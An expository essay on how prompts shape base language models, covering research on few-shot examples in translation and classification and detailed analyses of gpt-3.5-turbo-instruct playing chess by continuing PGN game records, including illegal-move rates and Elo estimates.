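Even identical scores would not prove the conclusion. If ten examples taught the model something useful but also distracted it, the two effects could cancel out. The scores with a single example show that this is a real possibility.

### How one example can do harm

Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered Babbage's score by 5.5 points and Curie's by 5.7. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that the example's content had contaminated the translations, because the model had treated the example and the new sentence as parts of a single story. After an example about a late train, it might translate a sentence about a sleeping cat as if the cat were waiting at the station. They report the same problem with other tasks when the prompt contained only a few examples.

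With OpenAI's prompt, however, one example raised the scores by 5.9 and 5.4 points. Both results make sense if an example can help in one way and hurt in another. OpenAI's zero-shot prompt often didn't make clear that the user wanted a translation, so an example could help a great deal. The colon prompt already made this clear, so an example would mostly hurt.

More examples should reduce contamination, since ten unrelated sentences don't look like one story. Curie's colon score did recover to 33.4 with ten examples. Reynolds and McDonell also suggest stating in the prompt that the examples are independent. Contamination can be useful if the user picks examples that resemble the new question.

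This explanation is plausible, but Reynolds and McDonell don't say how many outputs showed contamination. Xie and colleagues, who saw a similar dip in their small artificial models, blamed the unfamiliar structure of a prompt made of joined examples. To help separate the two explanations, a tester could use the same format with examples on different subjects and count how often words from the example wrongly appeared in the translation. If the structure alone caused the dip, the subject of the example should make little difference.

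### Separating failed attempts from failures to attempt

Reynolds and McDonell thought that scoring attempts separately, as they had recommended, would also test whether examples only locate the task. If they do, removing outputs with no attempt at translation should bring the zero-shot and 64-example scores close together. They expected the one-example score to stay below both, because contamination spoils translations the model does attempt.

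Suppose a tester grades each of 1,000 translations from 0 to 100. With no examples, the model attempts 600 sentences with an average grade of 35, and everything else gets zero, so the overall average is 21. With 64 examples, it attempts 980 sentences, again with an average of 35, and the overall average is 34.3. The difference of 13.3 points disappears when the tester counts only the attempts, so location explains all of it. If the attempts with 64 examples had averaged 38 instead, three points would still need another explanation. (BLEU pools its counts over the test set, so the arithmetic for BLEU is less tidy, but the reasoning is the same.)

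A model might skip the hardest sentences when the prompt is vague, which would make its remaining attempts look unusually good. A fair comparison would therefore use only the sentences that the model attempted under both prompts. The tester also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Language-detection software can catch a French continuation or a row of blanks, but not an English sentence that continues the story.

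Reynolds and McDonell didn't do this analysis, and they said they had looked only at average scores. Later translation studies provide parts of it. *Cedille* notes that smaller models often just repeated the text in its original language. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023), a study of the openly released model BLOOM, gives scores for the original outputs and for shortened versions. Shortening helps when a model translates correctly and then keeps writing, but not when the output contains no translation.

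### Examples with the wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what examples do more directly, by keeping their format but replacing the correct answers with random ones. In a prompt about film reviews, for example, a glowing review might carry the label "negative". If the model learned the task from its examples, its score should fall sharply.

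"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though GPT-3 and one other large model were tested on only six of these. Prompts normally contained 16 examples. The paper used each model in two ways, picking either the label that was most probable given the text or the label that made the text most probable. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones typically lowered the score by between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples.

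With only two possible labels, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 percent of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification, its score fell by nearly 10 percent but stayed well above its score without examples.

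Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Listing the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Performance depended much less on correct answers than on the sort of text, the possible answers and the layout, all of which help to identify a kind of document.

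Min and colleagues considered this consistent with task location, and cited Reynolds and McDonell. They disagreed that this makes examples unnecessary, because they thought examples were the easiest and least ambiguous way to specify a task. They also distinguished a narrow sense of "learning", picking up the connection between questions and answers from the prompt, from a broader one that includes adapting to the format and the range of possible answers. Their results suggest that the models learned only in the broader sense.

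Examples may therefore not help with a task the model hasn't already learned in some form. In a possible case from the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 was given 32 examples and got 49.4 percent on a two-choice test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. But a failure like this is hard to interpret, because someone might still find a prompt that works.

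The random-label result has limits too. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score on a dataset of financial news by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later research in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores. Their experiments didn't include translation, where the closest equivalent would be to pair each French sentence with the translation of a different one. That might do far more harm than a wrong label. In a related experiment they cite, pairing problems with the reasoning for other problems significantly lowered performance.

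### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Random labels show what a model can do when its examples contain no useful answers, but not whether it would use good answers if it needed them. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested both, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). The paper distinguished task recognition, which is identifying a familiar task from the look of the examples, from task learning, which is picking up a new link between inputs and labels.

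They compared three kinds of prompt. One had ordinary, correct labels. Another had ordinary labels assigned at random, so that only task recognition could help. The last had correct but meaningless labels, such as 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one, with no description of the task. They randomly reassigned the symbols for each prompt, partly because models already associated 0 with "negative". To do well with these labels, a model had to infer from the examples what each symbol meant.

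With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples in the prompt. Even GPT-3's smallest API model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above chance with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did badly, but scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with meaningless labels as with ordinary correct ones. LLaMA improved in the same way but still did worse with meaningless labels than with correct ones.

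This largely reconciles the earlier findings. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min's experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and 16 examples, a range in which task recognition accounts for most of the performance. Babbage and Curie are also in that range, so the translation experiment would probably have missed much of any task learning that larger models can do.

But a model that learns that 1 means "positive" must already be able to tell a positive review from a negative one, so the examples only teach it new labels. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, larger models gained much less from examples with meaningless labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to something it learned in training.

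The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that the two competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at using examples. By combining models to draw on both abilities, the researchers got two small models to outperform a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

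### Tasks that were not in the training data

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes examples much as Reynolds and McDonell did, as activating the right part of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. It adds that this originally required around 100 billion parameters. That threshold seems far too high, because examples more than doubled the translation score of Han's 760-million-parameter model, and Pan's smallest models could already recognise tasks.

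Some tasks seem to require more than activation. Brown and colleagues made up several that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in exactly that form, such as removing random symbols from the middle of a word. Scores rose with the number of examples, and faster in larger models. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics paper, contrasts the random-label result with research in which language models picked up patterns from areas outside their training. It concludes that models do sometimes use the answers in their examples.

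It is hard to be sure that a task is new to a large language model, because nobody can check every document in its training data. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on artificial tasks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a common setup that uses linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of numbers that determines how inputs turn into outputs. Training covers a fixed set of these tasks. If the model then handles fresh examples of a task from that set, it is retrieving the task, but if it handles a task from outside the set, it has learned something new from the prompt.

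In the simplest version, each task is to multiply the input by a fixed number. Suppose a model is trained only on "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", then given a prompt with the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and the input 4. If the model can only locate tasks, it will use the closest one from training, multiply by 2, and answer 8, but if it can learn from the prompt, it will multiply by 3 and answer 12.

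*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when each kind of behaviour appears. The researchers trained a simple statistical model called kernel regression on 16 tasks whose inputs were lists of five numbers. The model first learned the average of the training tasks, so it treated every prompt much the same. It then found a more general solution that came close to recovering tasks it had never seen. Finally, it memorised the 16 training tasks and lost much of that generality.

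The last phase follows from the training objective. If every training prompt comes from one of 16 tasks, the best possible predictor treats every new prompt as coming from one of them too. A perfect learner would therefore only locate tasks, and this one could learn new tasks only because it had not yet fitted its training data completely. This suggests a limit to the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model that has fitted its training text exactly uses the prompt to choose among known concepts. A real language model, trained on a vast range of text that it cannot fit exactly, might well both locate known tasks and learn new ones. However, kernel regression on 16 artificial tasks is very different from GPT-3, so this result gives a reason to expect such a mixture but does not measure it.

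Tests of newer language models suggest that learning from a prompt is possible but unreliable. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks built around 500 long contexts, each containing knowledge the model should not have from training. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. If the models had not already seen this material, task location alone cannot explain those successes. The failures are harder to attribute, since a model might learn the new knowledge but apply it incorrectly. GPT-5.1 is a chat model with extensive post-training, so its score is at best indirect evidence about what a base model can learn from a prompt.

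## Chess played by continuing a game record

Prompts are easier to compare on chess than on translation. Moves can be checked against the rules, and games against opponents of known strength show how good the legal moves are. Until September 2023, people who tested GPT models on chess mostly reported that the models couldn't play. On 18 September, Grant Slatton (2023) reported on X that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released, played at around 1800 Elo when he gave it a game record to continue. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a beginner might be rated 800, a good club player 1800 and the best humans just over 2800.

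Slatton had earlier tried to build a GPT-4 program that could play at about 1000 Elo. He used long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but the program still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Carlini found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher recalls in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) that GPT-3 proposed many illegal moves and that ChatGPT with GPT-4 lost to a beginner-level chess computer from the 1990s.

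One user advised Slatton to drop the explanations and stay close to a bare list of moves, so he gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a prompt that imitated the record of a grandmaster's game. The model played against Stockfish, a free chess engine that no human can beat at full power but that can be set to weaker levels. The model beat level 4, which Slatton put at 1700 Elo, and lost "respectably" to level 5, which he put at 2000. It made no illegal moves. Slatton blamed chat training for the earlier failures, and other users soon repeated his result.

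### The playing loop

Chess players store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format with a few header lines followed by numbered moves. This is a slightly shortened version of a prompt that Carlini used:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

Here "e4" means White moved a pawn to the square e4. Capital letters stand for the other pieces (N is a knight, K a king), "x" marks a capture and "O-O" is castling, a joint move of king and rook. Curly brackets enclose comments. A record ends with "1-0" if White won, "0-1" if Black won and "1/2-1/2" for a draw. Carlini's full prompt also had a header line giving the result as a draw.

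In this example the model plays Black. A short program runs the game as follows:

1. The program sends the record to the model and asks for a few tokens, usually at temperature 0.
2. It takes the first move from the output and ignores anything after it. Here the move was "e5", a standard reply.
3. It checks that the move is legal and adds it to the record.
4. It gives the new position to the opponent, then adds the opponent's reply. The record might now end "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3".
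5. It sends the longer record back to the model and repeats the process until the game is over.

The model has to work out where the pieces stand from the list of moves alone, like a person playing chess without seeing the board who can reread the moves.

Since a record contains both players' moves, the model can also predict its opponent's moves. Slatton noticed that after the model blundered, it could often predict the Stockfish move that punished the blunder. He suggested that a program could use these predictions to look a little way ahead, and that this might raise the model above 2000 Elo.

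Small details of the text can cause failures that have little to do with chess. In one of Carlini's games, a colleague castled on the king's side, so the record ended in "O-O". The model continued with "-O", which turned the colleague's move into "O-O-O", the notation for castling on the queen's side. This could happen because Carlini had left no space after the last move. He had left it out because the model's tokens usually include the space before a word, which makes a prompt ending in a space unusual text. He fixed the problem by adding a space in this one case.

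The limit on output length also matters. Acher allowed five or six tokens per move, which is plenty for "Nf6" but can be too few for "exd8=Q", in which a pawn captures a piece on the last rank and becomes a queen.

### Counting illegal moves

Slatton entered Stockfish's moves by hand, so he could play only a few games. Adam Karvonen, who later published research on chess-playing language models, automated the process. In his tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7 percent of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. The longest game lasted 147 moves. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, Karvonen traced many of GPT-4's losses to its own illegal moves.

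Acher ran a larger study on a budget of $100. He collected 878 games played by four OpenAI models, 573 of them by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In 439 of those 573 games, it played Stockfish at levels he estimated at 1300 to 2000 Elo. He counted a game as lost if the model produced anything other than a legal move, which happened in 70 of the 439 games, or 16 percent.

Acher's result nearly agrees with Karvonen's, though it sounds much worse. If 0.3 percent of Karvonen's 8,000 moves were illegal, there were about 24 failures in 180 games, affecting at most 13 percent of the games. Acher's 70 failures came in 23,066 moves, which is also 0.3 percent.

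A small failure rate per move adds up over a long game. If each move fails with probability f, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in n moves) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.003, this gives a 6 percent chance of at least one failure in a 20-move game, 14 percent in a 50-move game and 26 percent in a 100-move game. Acher's games against Stockfish lasted about 50 moves on average. To finish 99 percent of 50-move games without a failure, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 moves.

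Acher published all 70 of the outputs that ended a game. Most of them were not chess moves at all:

| Output | Number | Meaning in a game record |
|---|---|---|
| `1-0` or `1-` | 53 | White has won, or the start of that result |
| A promotion cut short, such as `gxh8=` | 6 | A pawn reaches the last rank, but the new piece is missing |
| The start of a comment, such as `{This` | 5 | A remark on the game, or the time on a player's clock |
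| An ordinary move, such as `Nxa3` | 6 | A move that the rules did not allow in that position |

The first three kinds account for 91 percent of the failures. All three are plausible text in a PGN file, where results and comments are common. The six illegal moves occurred in only 1.4 percent of the games and made up about one in 3,800 moves.

In 48 of the 49 games that ended with the full result "1-0", the model was playing Black, so it had in effect resigned. Acher checked these 48 positions with Stockfish. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other four were unclear. He considered the output an accident of text completion, but one that reflected an accurate judgment of the position. Strong human players usually resign before checkmate, so many real game records also end in lost positions.

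Acher's prompts may have encouraged the model to end games early. Both headers he used gave the result as "1-0", so when the model played Black, it was continuing the record of a game that White would win. A tester could check this by changing the header to "0-1" and counting how often the model still ended the game early.

The six forbidden moves are more like human errors. Acher examined eight such mistakes, apparently these six plus two from games with random openings. In three of them, the model moved a pinned piece, one that had to stay in place to shield the king. In three others, it moved a piece through an occupied square. In another, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour. The last was an impossible pawn move on move 174 of the longest game.

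The breakdown also helps explain why Slatton saw no illegal moves, and why Carlini saw none in at least a few thousand. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 3,000 moves should contain about nine failures. But if only forbidden moves count, the expected number is 0.8, with nearly an even chance of seeing none. Carlini's header, which listed the result as a draw, may also have made "1-0" less likely.

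Two other sets of Acher's games test how well the model kept to the rules in odd positions. In 61 games, its opponent chose legal moves at random. The model failed in 16 of these games, but 13 of the failures were unfinished promotions and three were comments, so it never broke a rule. Promotions were common because the model was usually winning easily. Of the 45 games without a failure, it won 44 and drew one by repetition. The token limit seems the most likely cause of the unfinished promotions, although Acher says that raising it did not help much.

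In the other set, each game began with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over. The model made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games. This is good evidence that it was not just repeating memorised games, because ten random moves almost always lead to a position that nobody has played before. A tester's claim that random openings made the model fail had circulated on X shortly before, but he corrected it after he and Acher ran further experiments.

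Acher's counts suggest that temperature affects legality, although he thought that neither temperature nor the choice of header made a significant difference. Against Stockfish, the model failed in 29 of about 101 games (29 percent) at temperature 0.8 and in 41 of about 338 (12 percent) at temperature 0. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The likely reason is that a higher temperature selects less probable tokens more often, and these include more illegal moves.

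The effect of the header is less clear. Acher's main header described a world championship match between two real grandmasters, while the altered one was shorter, with made-up names and lower ratings. At temperature 0, the model failed in 19 of 99 games with the altered header and in 22 of about 239 with the main one. But in 16 of those 19 failures, the model wrote the result "1-0", which it did almost only as Black. If it played Black more often with the altered header, that could explain the difference.

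### How strong the play was

The Elo system predicts a player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 50 percent, and a player rated 191 points above the opponent should score 75 percent. A tester can also work backward from results to estimate a rating. Acher used the International Chess Federation (FIDE) method, which takes the average rating of the opponents and adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the score.

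Against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in 439 games, or 32 percent, if every illegal output counts as a loss. This gives a rating of 1696, which implies that the average opponent was at about 1830. Leaving out the 70 failed games raises the score to 38 percent and the rating to 1743. Acher repeated the calculation for several subsets:

| Games against Stockfish | Without the failed games | With failures as losses |
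|---|---|---|
| All | 1743 | 1696 |
| Temperature 0 | 1789 | 1742 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1573 | 1519 |
| Temperature 0, altered header | 1808 | 1752 |
| Model as White | 1725 | 1715 |
| Model as Black | 1809 | 1671 |

The last two rows show that the second column is misleading because it leaves out failed games. In most of its failures as Black, the model wrote "1-0" in a lost position, so excluding them removes many of its defeats and makes it seem to play better as Black than as White. When failures count as losses, the model does 44 points better as White. White's usual advantage from moving first could explain that gap, so there is no clear sign that a header announcing a White win made the model play worse as Black.

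Temperature had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating by 223 points. By the formula above, a player with that advantage would score about 78 percent against the weaker one. Because a single bad move can lose a game, sampling unlikely moves even occasionally can lower the rating considerably. Changing the header made a difference of only ten points.

Acher's overall estimate was 1750 Elo, give or take 50, at temperature 0. This is close to Slatton's 1800 and to the 1700 suggested by Joel Eriksson, another early tester. Acher set the 50-point margin by judgment and did not calculate it as a confidence interval. With 439 games, chance alone gives a standard error of just under 20 points, and uncertainty about the opponents' strength is larger.

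### Why the rating is only approximate

A rating estimated from games is only as accurate as the opponents' ratings, and a weakened Stockfish has no fixed rating because its strength depends on the version, the computer, the time per move and how far ahead the tester lets it search. Acher warns that it is easy to choose settings that conflict with one another. He used Stockfish 16 and took the ratings for its skill levels from a discussion among its developers, who had calibrated them for one version.

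Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, measured how much the thinking time matters. He had level 15 play 5,000 games against level 9 with 0.01 seconds per move. Level 15 won 65.5 percent of them, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 100 Elo. According to Stockfish's developers, the same two levels are about 300 Elo apart at 120 seconds per move. However, the gap between levels 2 and 0 was about the same at both speeds, so a tester can't correct for the thinking time by multiplying every difference by the same factor. (Karvonen also gave the higher level the white pieces in every game, which probably exaggerated its advantage a little.)

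If Acher's opponents were 100 points weaker than he assumed, his estimate for the model would also fall by 100 points. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because an error in the opponents' ratings affects all the models in roughly the same way. These comparisons are still inexact if the models faced different mixes of opponent levels.

A weakened engine also doesn't play like a human with the same rating. It may defend perfectly for ten moves and then give away a piece, whereas a human club player makes smaller mistakes more regularly. A model that learned from human games might therefore do better or worse against the engine than against people. Neither Slatton's estimate nor Acher's came from a series of rated games against humans.

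There is also no single Elo scale for people. Acher first thought that a rating of 1750 would put the model in the top 30 percent of players on the free chess website Lichess at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. He revised this to the top 15 percent after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings. All these difficulties could put the estimate off by perhaps a hundred points or more, but the model can play chess, since it regularly won games against Stockfish at these levels.

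### Puzzles and human moves

Carlini tested the model on chess puzzles, which don't depend on Stockfish's rating. Lichess publishes about 3.5 million puzzles taken from real games, each with a position, a solution and a rating that rises when people fail to solve it. The puzzles don't include the earlier moves of the game, which the model's prompt must contain, so Carlini searched a sample of about 0.1 percent of the games on Lichess and matched several thousand puzzles to their game records.

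For each puzzle, Carlini's program gave the model the record up to the critical position and asked for a move. If the move was correct, the program added the opponent's reply and asked for the next one. The model passed only if it found the whole solution, and an illegal move counted as a failure. This standard is strict, since a model that finds each correct move with a probability of 0.8 will solve only about half of three-move puzzles. Carlini expected puzzles to be especially hard for the model, because they reward looking ahead and his program asked only for the next few tokens.

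He plotted the share of puzzles solved for ratings from 400 to 2400, and highlighted individual results that show how uneven the model's skill was. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 by capturing a defended piece with its queen. The capture looks like a blunder but wins, because the pawn that could take the queen has to stay where it is to prevent checkmate. In another position, the model missed a simple pawn advance that most players would find at once. He also used the puzzles to test whether an implausible game history harms the model's play.

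Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicts the move a human played. They used it as a comparison for Allie, a chess program they were building to play like a person. Their test set had 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. They left out the first five moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

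The prompts followed Carlini's format. The program always took the model's most probable output and substituted a random legal move in the rare cases where that output was illegal. The model matched 53.7 percent of the human moves. Allie, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on 91 million games, matched 55.7 percent. Maia, an earlier set of programs also built to imitate human players, matched 51.6 percent using the version closest to the players' ratings. The margin of error for each figure was 0.1 percentage points.

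These numbers show that a general language model could predict human moves about as well as programs designed for that purpose. They don't measure playing strength, because a perfect imitator of weak players would play badly. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to both sides. Zhang and colleagues point out that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had far more parameters than Allie and may have been trained on more chess, but that OpenAI never meant it to play chess. The test games were also public, so some could have been in its training data. On the other hand, Allie and Maia had information about the players' ratings. The sample prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rates the players at 2900 and 2800, and if every prompt had this header, the model had to infer the players' real level from their moves.

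The study also supports the view that Acher's set-up caused most of the unfinished promotions. In positions where the human promoted a pawn, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted the correct move 86 percent of the time, about as often as Allie and Maia. It could hardly have reached that accuracy if it regularly failed to name the new piece.

### The same test on other models

A PGN record is not enough to make a language model play chess well. In Acher's games, text-davinci-003 received the same kind of prompt as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but produced an illegal move in 72 of 73 games. Both models continued raw text, and OpenAI described their training as similar.

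| Model | Interface | Failed against Stockfish | Failed against random moves | Elo, failures as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 70 of 439 (16%) | 16 of 61 (26%) | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 51 of 52 (98%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | No estimate |
| gpt-4 | Chat | 30 of 94 (32%) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | No estimate |

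text-davinci-003 also failed in a different way, by producing correctly written but illegal chess moves. It failed about once every 12 moves, compared with once every 330 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and none of its games lasted more than 20 moves. It finished only one game legally, a 16-move loss to Stockfish at a low level. Changing the header made no difference.

The prompt had identified the task for text-davinci-003, since the model kept writing chess moves in the right notation. But it could not keep track of the pieces for long. In the mixture formula, the weight on chess records was high, but the probability of a good move within a chess record was low. The parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct must have contained much more chess skill. OpenAI has not published enough about the training of either model to explain the difference.

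Acher had to change the prompt for the chat models because they tended to answer a PGN record with explanations or with text that his program couldn't read as a move. He wrote a system message telling the model it was a top grandmaster in a serious game, and sent each earlier move, including the model's own, as a separate user message. He also had his program complete unfinished promotions for GPT-4, which he had not done for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

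Even with this help, GPT-4 failed in about twice as many of its games against Stockfish as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. Nearly all of GPT-4's 30 failures were chess moves that the rules forbade, about one in every 150 moves it made. Such moves were about 25 times rarer for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Yet GPT-4's longest game against Stockfish lasted 128 moves, and a tester who looked only at the share of legal moves would see little difference between its 99.3 percent and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 99.7 percent.

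GPT-4 was also a much weaker player. It scored 4.5 points in the 94 games against Stockfish, which gives a rating of 1305, or 1371 excluding the failed games. These ratings are less precise than those for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because the score is so close to zero. Two more wins would have raised the 1305 rating by almost 50 points. But GPT-4 won nearly every game it finished legally against the random player, scoring 58.5 points out of 59.

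The other chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did much worse. It completed only two games against Stockfish without an illegal move and lost both. Against the random player, it won all six games it finished legally, but illegal moves ended the other 17.

None of these comparisons alone shows a hidden ability, because each is between models with different weights. The closest to a proper comparison is Acher's remark that he first tried more directive prompts, such as "You play a chess game", and found them less effective than the PGN record. He gives no scores, so it isn't clear whether the model played slightly worse with those prompts or could hardly play at all.

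A better experiment would have tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against the same opponents with three kinds of prompt: a PGN record, a plain request for the next move, and an imitation of a chat. The comparison with chat models is also hard to repeat now, because OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Acher released the code for his experiments, so a tester could adapt it to compare prompts on an open model that plays chess well enough.

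## Predicting the players rather than playing to win

A language model continuing a game record predicts the next move in the text, whereas a chess engine looks for the move that gives it the best chance of winning. Carlini stresses that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "is not playing to win", even though it often does win. He guesses that most games posted online are good ones, so the most probable next move is usually good too.

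In one of Carlini's sample games, the model reached a strong position and then sacrificed a rook on move 21 for an attack that looked dangerous but didn't work. He found this very human. A model that predicts human players should reproduce their typical mistakes along with their good ideas, and it should play worse when the game record looks like it came from weaker players.

### The best move and the expected move

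The best move a model could find is the strongest one it would play under any prompt. The expected move is the one it considers most probable in the record it has. Suppose a rook sacrifice wins in some position, but a plain capture looks more natural. The mixture formula also works with groups of players in place of kinds of document, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Move | Strong players choose it | Weak players choose it | Prediction if the players are 90% likely to be strong | Prediction if they are 10% likely to be strong |
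|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice | 80% | 10% | 73% | 17% |
| Plain capture | 15% | 70% | 20.5% | 64.5% |

At temperature 0, the model plays the sacrifice after the first record and the capture after the second. The weights are the same both times, so the model has the skill to find the sacrifice even when it plays the capture. A tester who saw only the capture would probably conclude that the model lacked that skill.

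The same thing can happen in ordinary text. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post by Adam Karvonen, gives the example of GPT-3 answering the nonsense question "How do you sporgle a morgle?" with more nonsense. In a document that asks this question seriously, a nonsensical answer is more likely than an objection. Critics took such answers as evidence that the model understood nothing, but another user got GPT-3 to object to nonsense questions by prompting it to reply "yo be real" to them.

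### A joke opening

Carlini tested the idea with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king forward on the second move, wasting time and exposing the king. He gave the model his usual header, which listed two champions and their high ratings, followed by the moves "1. e4 e5 2. Ke2". A player trying to win would bring out a knight or a bishop. The model continued with "Ke7", moving its own king forward, which is one of the worst replies.

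Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking, and their opponents often join in. Carlsen and another grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, once did this. The header may have contributed, since it named Carlsen and gave the result as a draw. Even so, the model played a terrible move in a game between two very highly rated players.

This is only one position, but a lack of skill doesn't easily explain it. The model played sensible openings in its other games, and it could hardly have lost track of the pieces after two moves. A tester could also read the probabilities of the other replies. If ordinary developing moves came just behind "Ke7", the model would have had good replies available and ranked them lower only because they were less likely in a joke game.

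### The same position with a different history

A position can usually arise from many sequences of moves. In his second experiment, Carlini took positions from the Lichess puzzles and used a program called proofgame to find another legal sequence leading to each one. These sequences were very unlike real games. In one, a player lost a queen to a pawn while trying to promote another pawn to a knight, then gave the knight away.

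The model solved only about half as many puzzles with these histories as with the real ones, although the correct moves were the same. Its accuracy per move fell by less, because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. For a three-move puzzle, a drop from 80 to about 64 percent accuracy per move would halve the score.

Carlini offers two explanations. The strange moves may have made the record look like a game between weak players, so the model predicted weak moves even though it still had the skill to play better ones. Or they may have disrupted the model's internal representation of the board, so that it no longer tracked all the pieces correctly and really was worse at chess in those positions.

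The two explanations predict different mistakes. A model that is predicting weak play should choose poor but legal moves, whereas one that tracks the board incorrectly should also make more illegal moves, such as moving a captured piece. Carlini counted both illegal and incorrect moves as failures, so his scores don't distinguish between the explanations. Another test would use real games that reached the same position, some between beginners and some between experts. All of these move histories would be natural, so a lower score after the beginners' games would favour the explanation that the model is predicting weak play.

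In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the model made illegal moves in only two of 73 games with random openings, which is some evidence that it did not badly lose track of the board. Two failures are too few to show whether such openings made illegal moves more common than usual. The results also don't show how well the model played. Acher gave no rating for these games because the random moves soon gave one side a clear advantage, so the winner depended too much on luck. A whole game of implausible moves might also be harder to follow than ten.

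Other research partly supports both explanations. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a program that predicts human moves. Seeing earlier positions improved its predictions most for weaker players, probably because the history contained information about who was playing. That fits the first explanation. In support of the second, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) reports that a language model's predictions got worse when it could see less of the move history, even though the current position is in principle enough. A model that reconstructs the board from the moves has to handle the whole record correctly.

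*ChessArena* (2025) found that giving or withholding the move history changed a model's results by only 1 to 5 percent. This need not contradict Carlini, because withholding the history is a different test from giving a model a complete but absurd one. A model that can play without the history must receive the position in some other form, so it doesn't have to work out the board from the moves, and a missing history gives it no sign that the players are weak.

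### Whether the header matters

If the model predicts the players, naming two champions in the header should help it play better. Carlini says the names and ratings mattered "not that much", but that he didn't run an ablation, a test that removes one part at a time. It's slightly unclear which header he used. According to *UniMaia* (2026), his published code lists Carlsen as White and Kasparov as Black and leaves out the result, unlike the version in his blog post.

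Acher's altered header made almost no difference to the model's rating. But the players in his main header were rated 2885 and 2812, and those in the altered header were rated 2737 and 2612, so both headers described a game between grandmasters. *Debunking the Chessboard* shows that the model didn't need two famous names to play at that level, but it doesn't show how the model would play with no header, or with one that rated both players at 1200.

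The comparison was also too small to detect a modest effect. Only 99 games used the altered header, so the standard error of the difference is about 45 Elo points, and a real effect of 80 points could easily have gone undetected.

One plausible reason a header might do little is that the moves also contain evidence about the players. Suppose a header makes strong players 19 times as likely as weak ones, but each of the following moves is twice as common among weak players. After five such moves, weak players are the more likely explanation, at odds of 32 to 19. The header would have the most influence early in the game, when there are few moves to judge by.

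The second is that a model may not have learned to use ratings. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested this by changing the Elo rating in prompts to ChessGPT-Base, a language model trained on chess text, and found that the quality of its moves hardly changed. The researchers suggested that the model struggled to use the rating and may have learned an average way of playing for all ratings.

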